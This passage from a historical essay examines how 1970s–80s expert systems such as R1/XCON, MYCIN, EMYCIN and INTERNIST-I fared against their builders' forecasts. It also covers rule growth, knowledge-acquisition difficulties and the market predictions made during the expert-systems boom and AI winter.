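McDermott had tried to find the special cases in advance by asking the experts what they would normally do for each part of the job, then pressing them for exceptions. They typically assured him that he had heard everything relevant. But when they saw a faulty layout, they could immediately explain what was wrong with it, and the missing condition usually seemed obvious. He thought people store such knowledge in a way that makes exceptions very hard to recall without seeing a case that needs them. An expert's assurance that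 nothing is missing is therefore weak evidence, even if the expert would recognise every omission on seeing it.

### The validation and the 90% expectation

In October and November 1979, DEC ran R1 on its 50 most recently booked orders, and six experts checked the results. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the others. This was a far better test than the 1954 translation demonstration because DEC's customers had chosen the cases.

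The experts found 12 mistakes. If each was in a different order, R1 got 38 of the 50 right, or 76%, almost exactly what McDermott had promised. All but two mistakes concerned details finer than human configurers normally worked out, and the experts thought R1 was likely to do better than people, whose attention lapses. McDermott and a DEC engineer corrected the program after each batch of ten, and R1 then configured the failed orders correctly. These corrections showed that the known mistakes were easy to fix, but not how many others would appear in the next fifty orders.

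After the validation, people at DEC expected that R1 would soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly. Results from the first months of 1980 seemed to support this. McDermott reported in April that experts had examined more than 300 further orders and found all but nine acceptable, or about 97%. *R1* (1980), his conference paper describing the system as of June, called R1's configurations "consistently adequate".

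Then DEC introduced a form for reporting problems. From May to December 1980, staff at its assembly plants filed reports on about 40% of the orders that R1 processed. Many of these reports had nothing to do with R1's rules, so they don't imply a success rate of only 60%. McDermott sorted the problems into five classes of roughly equal size, so each accounts for about 8% of all orders. The table subtracts the classes one at a time, assuming one report per order and one cause per report.

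| Reports counted | Share of all orders |
|---|---|
| All reports | 40% |
| Without those where R1 was right and the person reporting was confused | 32% |
| Also without errors in the data that staff had typed in | 24% |
| Also without errors in the database of component descriptions | 16% |
| Also without incorrect rules, leaving only missing knowledge | 8% |

R1 handled about 76% of orders correctly if the component descriptions count as part of the program, as they would for a plant manager. Someone judging only the rules would put the figure at 84%, because DEC's engineers maintained the database of descriptions. Both figures are below 90%, but by much less than the 40% suggests. Both may also be too high, because unnoticed mistakes were never reported.

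McDermott did not explain why the figure was 97% in April and so much lower afterwards. "Acceptable" layouts may have been easier to produce than layouts that nobody at the plant complained about. By June the average order had also become considerably more complex. During the year, R1 went into use at all of DEC's American assembly plants, and McDermott's group was replacing the program with a rewritten version, which may have introduced new errors. Whatever the causes, the 97% reflected the orders and checking of early 1980 and did not hold for the rest of the year.

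McDermott judged in 1981 that R1 had still been "a very inexperienced configurer" at the end of the validation, because it had been given only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

### How simple orders hide rare ones

Fifty carefully checked orders can leave much undiscovered. Suppose the program needs a separate rule for each of 100 unusual situations, and each situation turns up in one order in 200. Without any of these rules, the program would still get a perfect score on simple orders, because they contain none of the situations. It would fail on 39% of ordinary orders, since the chance that an order contains at least one of the situations is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰.

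Now suppose experts check 50 ordinary orders, and the builder adds a rule for every unusual situation they meet. Each situation has a 78% chance of not appearing in 50 orders (0.995⁵⁰), so the program still lacks rules for about 78 of the 100. It gets all 50 orders right, but it will fail on about 32% of new ones. The builder would need to work through about 300 orders to cut failures to around 10%. These figures are invented, and real situations are not equally common. Builders tend to meet the common ones first, so each correction usually prevents fewer future failures than the one before.

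McDermott published figures that allow a similar calculation for R1 itself. He counted how often R1 used each of 666 rules on 20 sample orders, leaving out the rules that print the results. R1 used about a third of the rules on every order, about a third on none, and 36 (5.4%) on exactly one. If McDermott had written only the rules that 19 of the orders required, the remaining order would have needed, on average, 36 ÷ 20 = 1.8 rules that R1 lacked, and a single missing rule can be enough to spoil a layout.

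This check, like counting the additions for each French sentence at Georgetown, would have shown McDermott that 20 orders were far too few to learn from. It still underestimates the gap, because it includes only rules that somebody had already written.

### Corrections, new tasks and new products

In the spring and summer of 1980, McDermott and three colleagues rewrote R1 in a newer version of its programming language. The work took about four person-months and reduced R1 from the 750 rules it had in 1979 to about 500. The group eliminated about 150 rules by removing repetition, simplifying the procedure, or replacing several specific rules with one general rule. They dropped another 150 because the new version no longer needed the jobs those rules did, and they added about 50. The 1979 rule count was therefore an overestimate of how much knowledge R1 contained.

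By December 1980 R1 had about 850 rules. Of the roughly 350 new rules, only about 100 filled gaps that the problem reports had revealed. About 100 let R1 plan where the cabinets would stand in the customer's room. Previously it had set everything out in a straight line, without regard to the room's size. About 100 more dealt with customers who ordered many near-identical systems and wanted them arranged in a special way.

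The remaining 50 or so came from a misunderstanding about the job. DEC had wanted R1 partly to add parts that customers forgot, since about 20% of orders were incomplete. But in July 1980 a plant manager complained that this made R1 less useful. The plant assembled what it could from an incomplete order and asked the customer about the rest, so it needed a layout without the added parts. R1 had done what its builders intended, and no expert checking a layout for technical errors would have found the problem.

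The count kept rising after DEC took over the program. Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an edited version of a 1983 talk, describes the handover from inside DEC. KubeDojo's online history, *The Rule-Based Fortune*, gives counts from a 1984 article by Judith Bachant of DEC and McDermott. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives the 1987 figure. The last count comes from a University of Auckland course handout, *Configuring the Computer System*, which draws on *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989), a retrospective by Barker and O'Connor of DEC.

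| Date | Rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | about 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after the rewrite | about 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | about 850 | McDermott |
| 1982 | about 2,000 | KubeDojo |
| 1983 | 2,500 | Polit |
| November 1983 | about 3,300 | KubeDojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |
| September 1988 | 10,129 | University of Auckland |

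The 1979 prototype had about 2.5% of the rules in the last row, far less than McDermott's guess of half. But he was guessing about one computer, the VAX-11/780, and by November 1983 the program covered every system that DEC sold in significant numbers. The number of component descriptions had grown from 420 in 1979 to about 5,500 by then, and Neumann (1988), in *Configuration Expert Systems*, put the number of parts at about 20,000. The program had nearly two rules for every component in 1979 and about one for every three components by the time Neumann wrote. This suggests that most of the later growth came from DEC's expanding range of products, although these counts, unlike McDermott's for 1980, don't separate new products from corrections.

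A fairer assessment of McDermott's guess counts only the added rules that filled gaps in the original task. The rewrite replaced about 750 rules with 500 that did the same work, so the 100 rules that filled gaps in 1980 are equivalent to perhaps 150 old rules. The original task therefore needed at least 900 old rules, and the prototype had 250 of them, or about 28%. McDermott's guess was too high by a factor of a little under two.

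### Was R1 "quite easy" to extend?

In his April 1980 report, McDermott concluded from R1 that refining and extending the knowledge in a system of this type is "quite easy". When R1 made a mistake, he could usually find the rule responsible, ask an expert what the program should have done, and split the rule into two. Side effects of these changes were rare and mostly stayed within one part of the job.

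Work during the rest of 1980 supported his view. His group added the special arrangements and the handling of incomplete orders with hardly any change to the existing rules, and the handling of incomplete orders took less than a person-month to add. Two DEC employees extended R1 to another computer, the VAX-11/750. New maintainers, some with almost no programming experience, needed about three months to become proficient. Polit was less positive. He reported that DEC could not simply keep the university's program running, and that its staff needed about a year and a lot of help before they could maintain it themselves. He thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

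By 1987 the claim no longer held. Soloway and colleagues reported that the program still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change, while about half of its 6,200 rules changed every year. DEC's staff therefore had to change about 3,100 rules a year, four times as many as the whole program had contained in September 1979. Neumann attributed the difficulty to tricks that programmers had used over the years to make rules apply in the right order. Some rules also served several situations at once, so a person changing one could not be sure what it had originally been for.

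Much of this work would have been necessary even if the 1979 rules had been perfect, because DEC kept changing its computers. DEC had estimated that 40–50% of its product knowledge changed each year, and Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993), found that some of AT&T's telephone equipment changed almost as fast. It was fair to call a program of several hundred rules "quite easy" to change when its author still understood all of them, but McDermott mistakenly stated this as a general lesson, without a limit on size.

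He also forecast in the same report that R1 would be "fully competent in its little domain" once it could plan the layout of a customer's room. It gained that ability in the autumn of 1980, while the plants were still reporting missing and incorrect rules. R1 did eventually meet the 90% expectation. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders and was 95–98% accurate, according to Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. The same page puts the savings at $25 million a year, while the Auckland handout reports DEC's own claim of about $40 million.

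McDermott was luckier in his choice of computer than he realised at the time. He and DEC had almost started with the older PDP-11, which had more than ten times as many components and less definite rules for combining them. He thought DEC would probably never have adopted R1 if they had started with it.

By 1981 he had become more cautious in his forecasts. He warned that R1 would always make mistakes, and doubted that all of its supporters at DEC understood this. He wrote that adding knowledge piece by piece tends to make a program convoluted, and that R1 would probably need more than one rewrite. By 1987 DEC was writing a successor in a new language, RIME, because its staff found R1 so hard to change.

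## Moving an expert system to a new domain

R1's rules dealt with DEC's computers and would have been useless for any other job. Its inference engine, the part of the program that chose and applied the rules, contained nothing about computers. Many builders of expert systems therefore hoped to reuse one good engine and write only new rules for each new field. They called an engine without its rules a shell.

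The best-documented attempt to move an expert system to a new domain started from MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s. MYCIN advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood.

### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN had about 500 rules. Rule 036, for example, applies to a bacterium grown in a laboratory from a patient's sample. If the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped, and able to grow without oxygen, there is "suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*.

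The engine used backward chaining, which means it worked backwards from the question it had to answer, as van Melle explains in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. To decide which organisms needed treatment, it looked up the rules on that subject, which required the organism's identity. It then looked up the rules on identity, including Rule 036, which required the stain, the shape and the response to oxygen. For each of these it tried further rules, and if they gave no answer it asked the doctor. If the doctor didn't know either, the engine ignored the rule and tried others. This method keeps the questions relevant, although a consultation still took 50 or 60 of them.

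The 0.6 in Rule 036 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Suppose the stain has a certainty of 1, the shape 0.9 and the response to oxygen 0.7. MYCIN took the lowest value and multiplied it by the strength of the rule, which gives 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for *Bacteroides*. If a second rule supports the same conclusion with a strength of 0.5, it adds half of the difference between 0.42 and 1, for a total of 0.42 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.42) = 0.71. In general, two positive factors *x* and *y* combine to *x* + *y*(1 − *x*).

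In *Major Lessons from This Work* (1984), MYCIN's builders admitted that their probabilistic justification for how it combined the strengths of its rules was flawed. The method works only if few rules bear on each conclusion. Thirteen rules with a strength of 0.3 are enough to raise a conclusion to 0.99, even if they all rest on much the same evidence. Experts also gave higher numbers to organisms that were dangerous to leave untreated, so the numbers did not reflect likelihood alone. In practice, the builders found that MYCIN's advice hardly depended on the exact values, and that experts needed only four or five levels.

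MYCIN's knowledge and engine were not quite as separate as its design suggested, which matters for reusing the engine. The engine did not pursue a rule if the support for any of its conditions was 0.2 or lower, which saved the doctor many pointless questions. Experts sometimes chose the numbers in their rules to suit this threshold. For example, two rules that each gave *Streptococcus* 0.1 support combine to 0.19, just too little for MYCIN to consider it further. Moving those rules to an engine with a threshold of 0.15 would have changed the diagnosis.

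### The blinded evaluation

In 1979, Victor Yu and colleagues published a test of MYCIN's advice on meningitis. For each of ten cases from a county hospital, they collected ten prescriptions: one from MYCIN, one each from seven Stanford physicians and a medical student, and the treatment the patient had received. Eight infectious-disease specialists from other institutions judged the prescriptions without knowing their source.

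The judges found MYCIN's prescription acceptable in 65% of their ratings. The five Stanford faculty specialists scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. Each prescriber received 80 ratings, so MYCIN had 52 acceptable ratings and the best specialist had 50, far too small a difference to show that MYCIN was better. The builders concluded only that MYCIN's advice was as appropriate as that of Stanford's experts.

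MYCIN's score of 65% would have looked poor without the comparison with specialists, none of whom scored as high. In earlier tests without this blinding, judges had approved about 75% of MYCIN's advice, and its builders had started to wonder whether disagreement among experts made a higher figure impossible for anyone.

All ten cases were meningitis, so the test gave no evidence about blood infections or other diseases. It also didn't measure whether doctors would use MYCIN, what it would cost, or whether patients would do better. The builders had intended to try the program on hospital wards but never did, and they stopped developing its knowledge of infections in 1978. MYCIN needed computers that hospitals didn't have, and few doctors wanted to type answers to 50 questions when they could telephone a specialist. The builders had assumed that doctors would adopt a program that performed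 well on a problem they really had, an assumption they later called naive.

### Car horns, lungs, aircraft wings and blood

In the autumn of 1974, William van Melle set out to test the claim that MYCIN's engine was general. He reasoned that if it was, a builder could replace the medical rules with rules about another subject and have a working program. According to *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine*, he chose the horn circuit of a car and wrote fifteen rules from a 1975 Pontiac service manual. The program worked, but this was weak evidence that the engine could handle a hard subject, because the manual already set out the diagnosis step by step and none of the rules involved uncertainty. It was a better test of whether the engine contained anything specific to medicine, which it did in a few places. For instance, the code sometimes used the word "organism" to mean "cause".

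Van Melle and his colleagues developed the engine into a shell, EMYCIN (for "essential MYCIN"), and others at Stanford used it to build several new programs.

PUFF interpreted breathing tests at Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. Physiologists there had tried for several years to write such a program without finding a workable procedure. Using EMYCIN, and with help from Stanford, they built a small system within a few months that did well on some lung disorders. Aikins, Kunz and colleagues (1983), in *PUFF*, describe how the team refined the rules on 107 old cases until the hospital's expert was satisfied, then froze the program and ran it on 144 new ones. When diagnoses within one degree of severity were counted as agreeing, PUFF agreed with that expert 96% of the time and with a physician from another medical center 89% of the time. The two physicians agreed with each other 92% of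 the time. For restrictive lung disease, PUFF's agreement was 99% with the hospital's expert and 85% with the outside physician. PUFF's rules evidently reflected one physician's judgement, including some points on which another good physician would differ.

Unlike MYCIN, PUFF went into routine use. From 1979 it handled about ten patients a day, and physicians accepted about 85% of its reports unchanged. Most of their changes only added a comparison with earlier visits, which PUFF could not make.

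However, the version in daily use no longer contained EMYCIN. The team had used the shell to work out what the rules should be, but it ran on a large research computer at Stanford, so they rewrote the rules as ordinary BASIC procedures for the hospital's own machine.

SACON applied the engine outside medicine, advising engineers on how to set up MARC, a program that simulates how structures such as aircraft wings and bridges behave under load. An engineer needed about a year to learn to use all of MARC's options well. Bennett and Engelmore report in *Experience Using EMYCIN* that the engine needed no significant reprogramming, although they found traces of medicine in the wording of its questions and advice. SACON did not use certainty factors, because it assumed the worst loads a structure might bear and its rules could therefore give definite conclusions.

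Bennett also helped build CLOT, which diagnosed bleeding disorders. A third-year medical student supplied the knowledge, and the first version took three days.

| Program | Task | Rules | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Treating infections | 450–500 | About two years |
| PUFF | Interpreting breathing tests | 64, later 400 | A few months for a small first version |
| SACON | Choosing a method of structural analysis | 170 | About four person-months |
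| CLOT | Diagnosing bleeding disorders | 63 | Three days, or about 60 person-hours |

The three days spent on CLOT and the two years spent on MYCIN covered different work. MYCIN's builders also had to write the engine, and their two years included finding and correcting errors in the rules. No expert physician had yet corrected CLOT's rules. In *Research on Expert Systems*, Buchanan (1981) reported an estimate by the British AI researcher Donald Michie that a rule set for his own shell grew by about two rules a week, counting the time spent finding and fixing mistakes. At that rate, 63 rules would take about seven months. Bennett and Engelmore expected CLOT's basic structure to make the remaining work faster, but said they had not been able to test this.

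How much time EMYCIN saved is also uncertain, because nobody built the same program both with and without the shell. The closest comparison is PUFF, where a few months of work with EMYCIN produced what several years of earlier work had not, but the physiologists gained the help of a team of Stanford computer scientists along with the software.

### Which problems suited the engine

By 1984 MYCIN's builders could describe fairly precisely which problems EMYCIN worked for. The answer had to come from a fixed list, such as MYCIN's 120 organisms, and the facts had to be available all at once. The vocabulary needed to describe a case had to be small and known in advance. The problem had to be hard enough for practitioners to want advice, but not so hard that an expert would need dozens of hours to solve it. Diagnosis usually meets these conditions. EMYCIN was poorly suited to planning or constructing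 something, and to following a situation as it changed.

The form of the problem mattered more than its subject. SACON dealt with metal and loads, but it chose from 36 classes of analysis, much as a doctor chooses from a list of diseases. Choosing a combination of drugs was part of MYCIN's own job, but it did not fit the engine because it meant satisfying several requirements at once, such as covering every likely organism with as few drugs as possible. The builders had to write special procedures for it. They also gave up on EMYCIN for VM, which monitored patients on breathing machines, and for ONCOCIN, which advised on cancer treatment. R1's task of fitting parts into cabinets would have been a bad match too.

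As a forecast, van Melle's 1974 claim was right about diagnosis but too broad for everything else. The 1984 description fits all the cases, but it was written with knowledge of most of them. The successes also came from carefully chosen problems, and an engineer who picked one at random would have had less success with EMYCIN. Aikins and colleagues chose breathing tests partly because all the data came from one laboratory, were reliable, and were already in a computer. They noted that MYCIN's advice had often suffered because the program had no information about a patient's other diseases, a problem they expected to avoid.

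The builders also expected that the number of rules would not be a limiting factor for most problems, although the largest set they had worked with was MYCIN's. They were probably thinking of the computer's memory and speed. R1 later grew to more than ten times the size of MYCIN's rule set, and the problem was that people could no longer change it safely.

### Gathering the knowledge again

Each new program reused the engine almost unchanged but none of the knowledge. Even PUFF and CLOT, which were medical programs, started with no rules. This was less surprising for the program that dealt with aircraft wings. The rules took up little space compared with the rest of the software, so a program's size was a misleading guide to the work involved. The builders called obtaining the rules "the critical bottleneck".

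McDermott had found that experts could correct a faulty layout much more easily than list exceptions, and the Stanford group found the same in medicine. An expert's first rules were often too general, and the best way to improve them was to run a case and ask what was wrong with the result. Bennett and Engelmore got the most from their structural engineer by pretending to be the program. They asked for the rule that would settle the main question, then for the rules that would settle each of its conditions, and so on. They warned that without such a plan, experts usually produced "a confused and unusable web of facts".

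Moving an expert system to a new domain required a knowledge engineer, a person who understood the software and learned enough of the subject to question the expert. The Stanford group tried to replace the knowledge engineer with tools that let experts enter rules themselves. The tools helped with correcting existing rules, but the group judged its efforts to replace the engineer "largely unsuccessful". Experts also seemed to have less time for the work as the subject became more complicated. The group also considered having a program read medical journals, but simplifying the articles enough for the program to process them would have taken as much thought as writing the rules by hand.

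Adding more experts did not solve the problem either, because they disagreed and used different concepts. The group found that it worked best to put one person in charge of keeping the rules consistent. Some of the government agencies it asked for money seem to have expected the work to be much easier. By the builders' account, these agencies believed that copying sentences from textbooks into rules would produce clinical expertise.

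Knowledge that worked for one purpose could fail at another within the same field. The MYCIN group built a tutoring program called GUIDON around MYCIN's rules, assuming that rules good enough to treat patients would also be good enough to teach students. They weren't, because they often left out the steps between a symptom and a conclusion, which students needed but specialists didn't. Part of the group went on to reorganise the knowledge in a new program, NEOMYCIN.

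### INTERNIST-I

At the University of Pittsburgh, the computer scientist Harry Pople and the physician Jack Myers tried to avoid narrowness with INTERNIST-I, a program designed to diagnose diseases across all of internal medicine. For each disease, the program listed findings, with one number for how strongly a finding suggested the disease and another for how often patients with the disease had the finding.

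Buchanan reported that by 1981 the program covered about 500 diseases, or about 80% of internal medicine by Pople's estimate. This had taken Myers, working full time, and several colleagues and students more than ten years. Buchanan called the program the most notable exception to the rule that expert systems covered only a small part of a field, but said Pople and Myers had achieved this breadth by giving up depth.

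The 80% was the share of the field's diseases in the program's database, not the share of patients it would diagnose correctly. Randolph Miller, Pople and Myers tested the program's diagnoses in 1982, using 19 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as exercises. The patients had 43 confirmed diagnoses between them. INTERNIST-I found 25, the doctors who had treated the patients found 28, and the experts who discussed the cases in the journal found 35.

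The program came close to hospital doctors on cases chosen for their difficulty, but its builders concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use. It could not reason about where organs are in the body or how an illness develops over time. It sometimes attributed a symptom to the wrong disease, and it could not explain its conclusions. Adding the remaining 20% of diseases would have corrected few of these faults, since most lay in how the program reasoned.

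Pople planned a successor, CADUCEUS, that would represent causes and deal better with patients who had several diseases at once, but it never reached routine clinical use. In the 1980s, Miller, Myers and Fred Masarie developed a less ambitious system, QMR (Quick Medical Reference), which ran on a personal computer. Doctors could use it to look up the findings of a disease, compare two diseases or get a list of possible diagnoses to consider, and they remained responsible for the decision. Miller and his colleagues kept the knowledge that Myers had spent years collecting and changed what the software did with it, the reverse of what had happened with EMYCIN. They could reuse the knowledge because the subject was still internal medicine.

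### Cholera

John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, gave the best-known account of how such programs fail in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). In his example, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before that, because cholera kills by draining the body of fluid, which a doctor would replace first.

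McCarthy called programs "brittle" if they were "difficult to extend beyond the scope originally contemplated by their designers" and usually did not recognise their own limits. MYCIN had information about bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs but no representation of illness or death, so it could not detect that a treatment was pointless for a patient who would not live to finish it.

The example is a slightly unfair test of the builders' forecasts, because they made MYCIN for blood infections and meningitis and never promised that it would treat cholera. McCarthy himself thought it did reasonably well if the user had common sense and understood its limits, and he expected a doctor to know that the diarrhoea needed treatment too.

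MYCIN's builders had also described the problem in general terms. Three years earlier, Buchanan had listed "little knowledge of own scope and limitations" among the features of existing expert systems. In their 1984 review, the group wrote that MYCIN relied on its users being cooperative and knowledgeable, and that they knew of no safeguard against malicious or ignorant ones. In an example they credited to McCarthy, MYCIN accepted his entry that a sample of amniotic fluid came from a male patient.

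These warnings were accurate, but they were in papers for other researchers, and a doctor using MYCIN would have seen only a confident prescription. The program did display "unrecognized response" when a user entered a bacterium it did not have on file, such as the newly identified cause of Legionnaires' disease. But it had cholera on file, with a matching drug, so nothing alerted the user that the case was outside its domain.

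McCarthy wanted researchers to work out how to give programs common sense. The Cyc project took on this task from 1984 by writing out everyday knowledge by hand. For their own narrow task, PUFF's builders had guarded against the lack of common sense more simply, by giving their program only breathing tests from one laboratory and having a physician check every report before signing it.

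## What expert-system builders forecast in the 1980s and what happened

While MYCIN's builders were describing its limits in research papers, companies were selling expert systems to industry. Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of the Stanford work, helped found two of them, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp. By a textbook estimate that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, including robots, vision systems and special hardware as well as expert systems. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. Then several suppliers closed, customers lost interest and research funding became harder to get, in a period people now call an AI winter.

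Many of the boldest forecasts came from people who sold the products, advised buyers or ran government programmes. Some researchers also promised too much, which is the usual explanation for what happened, but several of the best-known warned against the boom while it was still growing.

### Expectations of useful programs

Muehlhauser concluded that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about commercially useful programs for narrow tasks. The collection of forecasts he examined includes only three about human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computer power and had little connection to expert systems. It would therefore be unfair to judge the boom's forecasts by the absence of human-level AI in 1990. The claims to assess are that narrow programs would do narrow jobs well, sell in large numbers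 and last.

Press coverage was more sceptical than its reputation suggests. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened by comparing machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, but most of it described how hard it was to make even simple programs work. Patrick Winston of MIT worried in the article that a fad would create "romantic expectations" and then "great disappointment, as happened before". Two years later the same journalist reported that Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, a Yale language researcher, thought expert systems used 20-year-old techniques that had become practical only because computers were cheaper. The journalist judged that the applications in which expert systems would improve on human experts were "very specialized and very few".

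The forecast was right that the systems would be "very specialized", but whether it was right about "very few" depends on what counts as improving on an expert. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a trade newsletter's yearly review, estimated that several hundred large systems and several thousand small or medium ones were working. But most of the smaller ones did modest jobs, such as helping staff troubleshoot equipment, and by the newsletter's estimate only a small minority of all the systems had ever played the role of an expert.

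Some builders were just as careful. Randall Davis of MIT (1982) distinguished the field's "Land of Accepted Wisdom" from its "vast unknowns". Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) gave much more specific advice, based partly on their own work at Xerox. They recommended tasks that take an expert an hour or two, because simpler software could probably handle a job of a few minutes, and a job of more than a few hours usually needed too much knowledge. They called common-sense knowledge a "tar pit" and advised against tasks that required understanding English or people's intentions. They wrote that a small demonstration might take a few months, but a large system would take years and tens of person-years of work. Their account of these limits has held up well for systems built from hand-written rules.

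The optimists were less specific. A 1983 book by Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck presented Japan's plans for intelligent computers as a challenge to American leadership in computing. In October 1987, when some American suppliers were already in trouble, the summary of *Expert Systems in Business*, a report by the British consultancy Butler Cox Foundation, announced "a new era of computing" in which computers would increasingly automate professional and technical work, but gave no date. Language models now do a good deal of such work, so the forecast looks more accurate for computers in general than for the expert systems it was about.

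The market researcher INPUT (1985) told its clients that people were certain to overrate expert systems and then undervalue them, which is what happened. In the nineteenth century, Ada Lovelace had said the same of new inventions. INPUT could not tell its clients whether expert systems were overrated or undervalued at the time, which those deciding whether to buy would have wanted to know.

### The Dark Ages panel, 1984

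At the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Drew McDermott, who had complained about wishful program names eight years earlier, chaired a panel on whether expectations for AI had risen too high. The transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), begins with his worst case for the next five years.

| McDermott's worst case for 1989 | Position by about 1990 |
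|---|---|
| Strategic Computing, a US military research programme, collapses as its autonomous vehicles fail to roll | Still running; a test vehicle had driven itself slowly along roads, but none was in service |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project goes nowhere, and the Japanese government leaves computing | Still running |
| Every start-up company fails | Several closed in 1987 and 1988, but the American suppliers' total income from tools rose in 1989 |
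| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and other large companies lose interest | Texas Instruments kept "a very low profile" but still sold AI products |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Money became scarcer but did not run out |
| Researchers rename their projects | Under way |

An audience member at the panel, from one of America's 50 largest companies, said that the company's AI group already preferred the term "knowledge systems" to "expert systems" and was trying to stop using the term "AI".

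McDermott did not think the worst case was very likely, "nor even a milder version of it". He was right about the worst case, but a milder version did happen. In *Implications for AI Research*, which compares the expert-systems boom with the current one, Senator (2026) dates the AI winter from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s and says that research funding and commercial investment both fell significantly. McDermott gave no probability, but if "not very likely" meant 20%, his Brier score for the milder version would be 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have scored. He deserves credit for describing the danger in detail and urging his colleagues to prevent it.

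Schank told the panel that ten years earlier the AI researcher Eugene Charniak had warned him he was promising too much, and he had replied that he thought he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he said, adding that he might not manage it in fifty. He did not list the promises, so nobody can score them individually. If they included programs that could read a story and answer questions about it, his ten-year forecast was far too optimistic and his doubt about fifty years was probably too pessimistic, since language models could do this within forty years.

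Schank also expected the boom to end after large companies set up AI groups with people who had only read a book on the subject. When these groups produced less than expected, company presidents would complain to the Secretary of Defense, and research funding would suffer. The first half of this forecast was good, because major companies did later cut back or close their expert-system work. It is unclear whether their presidents' complaints affected military funding.

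Ron Ohlander spoke for DARPA, the US defence research agency that ran Strategic Computing. He predicted many failures, enough important successes to keep people interested, and a shakeout among hardware makers and expert-system companies "in the not too distant future". This was probably the panel's best forecast. Symbolics and other makers of special computers for running Lisp, the main AI programming language, lost their market to cheaper general-purpose workstations.

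Ohlander was too confident about his own agency's funding, which he expected to continue and probably grow. When a questioner reminded him that DARPA had cut back its research on understanding speech after a disappointing five-year project in the 1970s, he replied that the chances of that happening again were "nil". At a 2018 meeting of expert-system founders, recorded in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), the military contractor Brian McCune recalled a discussion in 1989 about whether to "kill off all the AI funding". By his account, the funding survived because of the argument that one logistics program had saved the Defense Department enough to pay for 25 years of AI research. McCune was speaking almost thirty years later, so the date and the sum may be unreliable. But if he was even roughly right, there was a real chance of a severe cut.

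The other two researchers on the panel were more hopeful. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected an "AI dusk" in which the bubble would shrink without bursting. He criticised people who saw a few working systems and assumed that "all it takes is more of the same", such as 30,000 rules. But he rejected a comparison with machine translation, because he thought AI now had a more solid basis.

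John McDermott, who built R1, doubted that disappointed customers would turn against AI. He expected them to become better informed and keep paying, since even a program that fell short of their hopes would be useful. When someone in the audience asked for successful systems other than R1, he named several but did not know how much most of them were used or what they saved. He predicted that the list would be much longer in a few years, and it was. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use, with 97% of the papers dating from 1986 or later. He was right that builders would produce more useful programs, but customers lost interest anyway.

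### Sales forecasts and the shell companies

Sales forecasts from the boom are much easier to check than statements about a new era. The Cutter newsletter published its forecasts for 1989 alongside its estimates of what American suppliers then sold. It described its methods as "less than scientific".

| Type of tool for building expert systems | Sold in 1988 | Forecast for 1989 | Sold in 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
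| Medium-priced, for PCs and workstations | 3,500 | 7,000 | 4,500 |
| For mainframe computers | 175 | 400 | 237 |
| Written in Lisp | 900 | 1,100 | 970 |
| For one type of problem | 100 | 200 | over 200 |

Sales of the first two types were 36% and 41% below the forecasts. Part of the first error came from bad data, because the newsletter had originally put the 1988 figure at 4,500. Sales of cheap PC tools also fell short of the forecast of 70,000. Every type in the table sold more than in 1988, so the newsletter was usually right that sales would grow but wrong about how fast.

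The newsletter graded its eleven written predictions for 1989 more leniently, scoring eight as right, one as mostly right and two as wrong. One of the eight was that the market would grow slowly. The newsletter added that growth had been a little faster than expected, although a few pages earlier it had admitted that most of its sales forecasts were too high. It also credited itself for predicting that general-purpose Lisp tools and the makers of Lisp machines would "all but disappear" in 1989, although it estimated that sales of Lisp tools had risen by about 8%.

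The same issue declared that "the AI winter is over" and predicted that 1991 and 1992 would be even better than 1990. Its editor, Paul Harmon, said at the 2018 meeting that the idea of every company running several expert systems had not worked out in decades, and that the business model "was wrong to begin with".

Brad Allen of Inference, which sold a tool called ART, explained at the meeting why the early figures had misled the companies. Inference was taking in a million dollars a month soon after it began shipping, but Allen called this "an illusion because it was all early adopters", many of them supported by government money. These buyers wanted to find out what the technology could do, and once they had, many stopped buying or built their own systems. Forecasting the whole market from them was much like forecasting Russian translation from the sentences of 1954. The next group of customers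 was different. Feigenbaum remembered trying to move an IntelliCorp product from the research group at the oil company Shell into its everyday computing. The manager in charge thought Feigenbaum was crazy to want Lisp on the company's machine.

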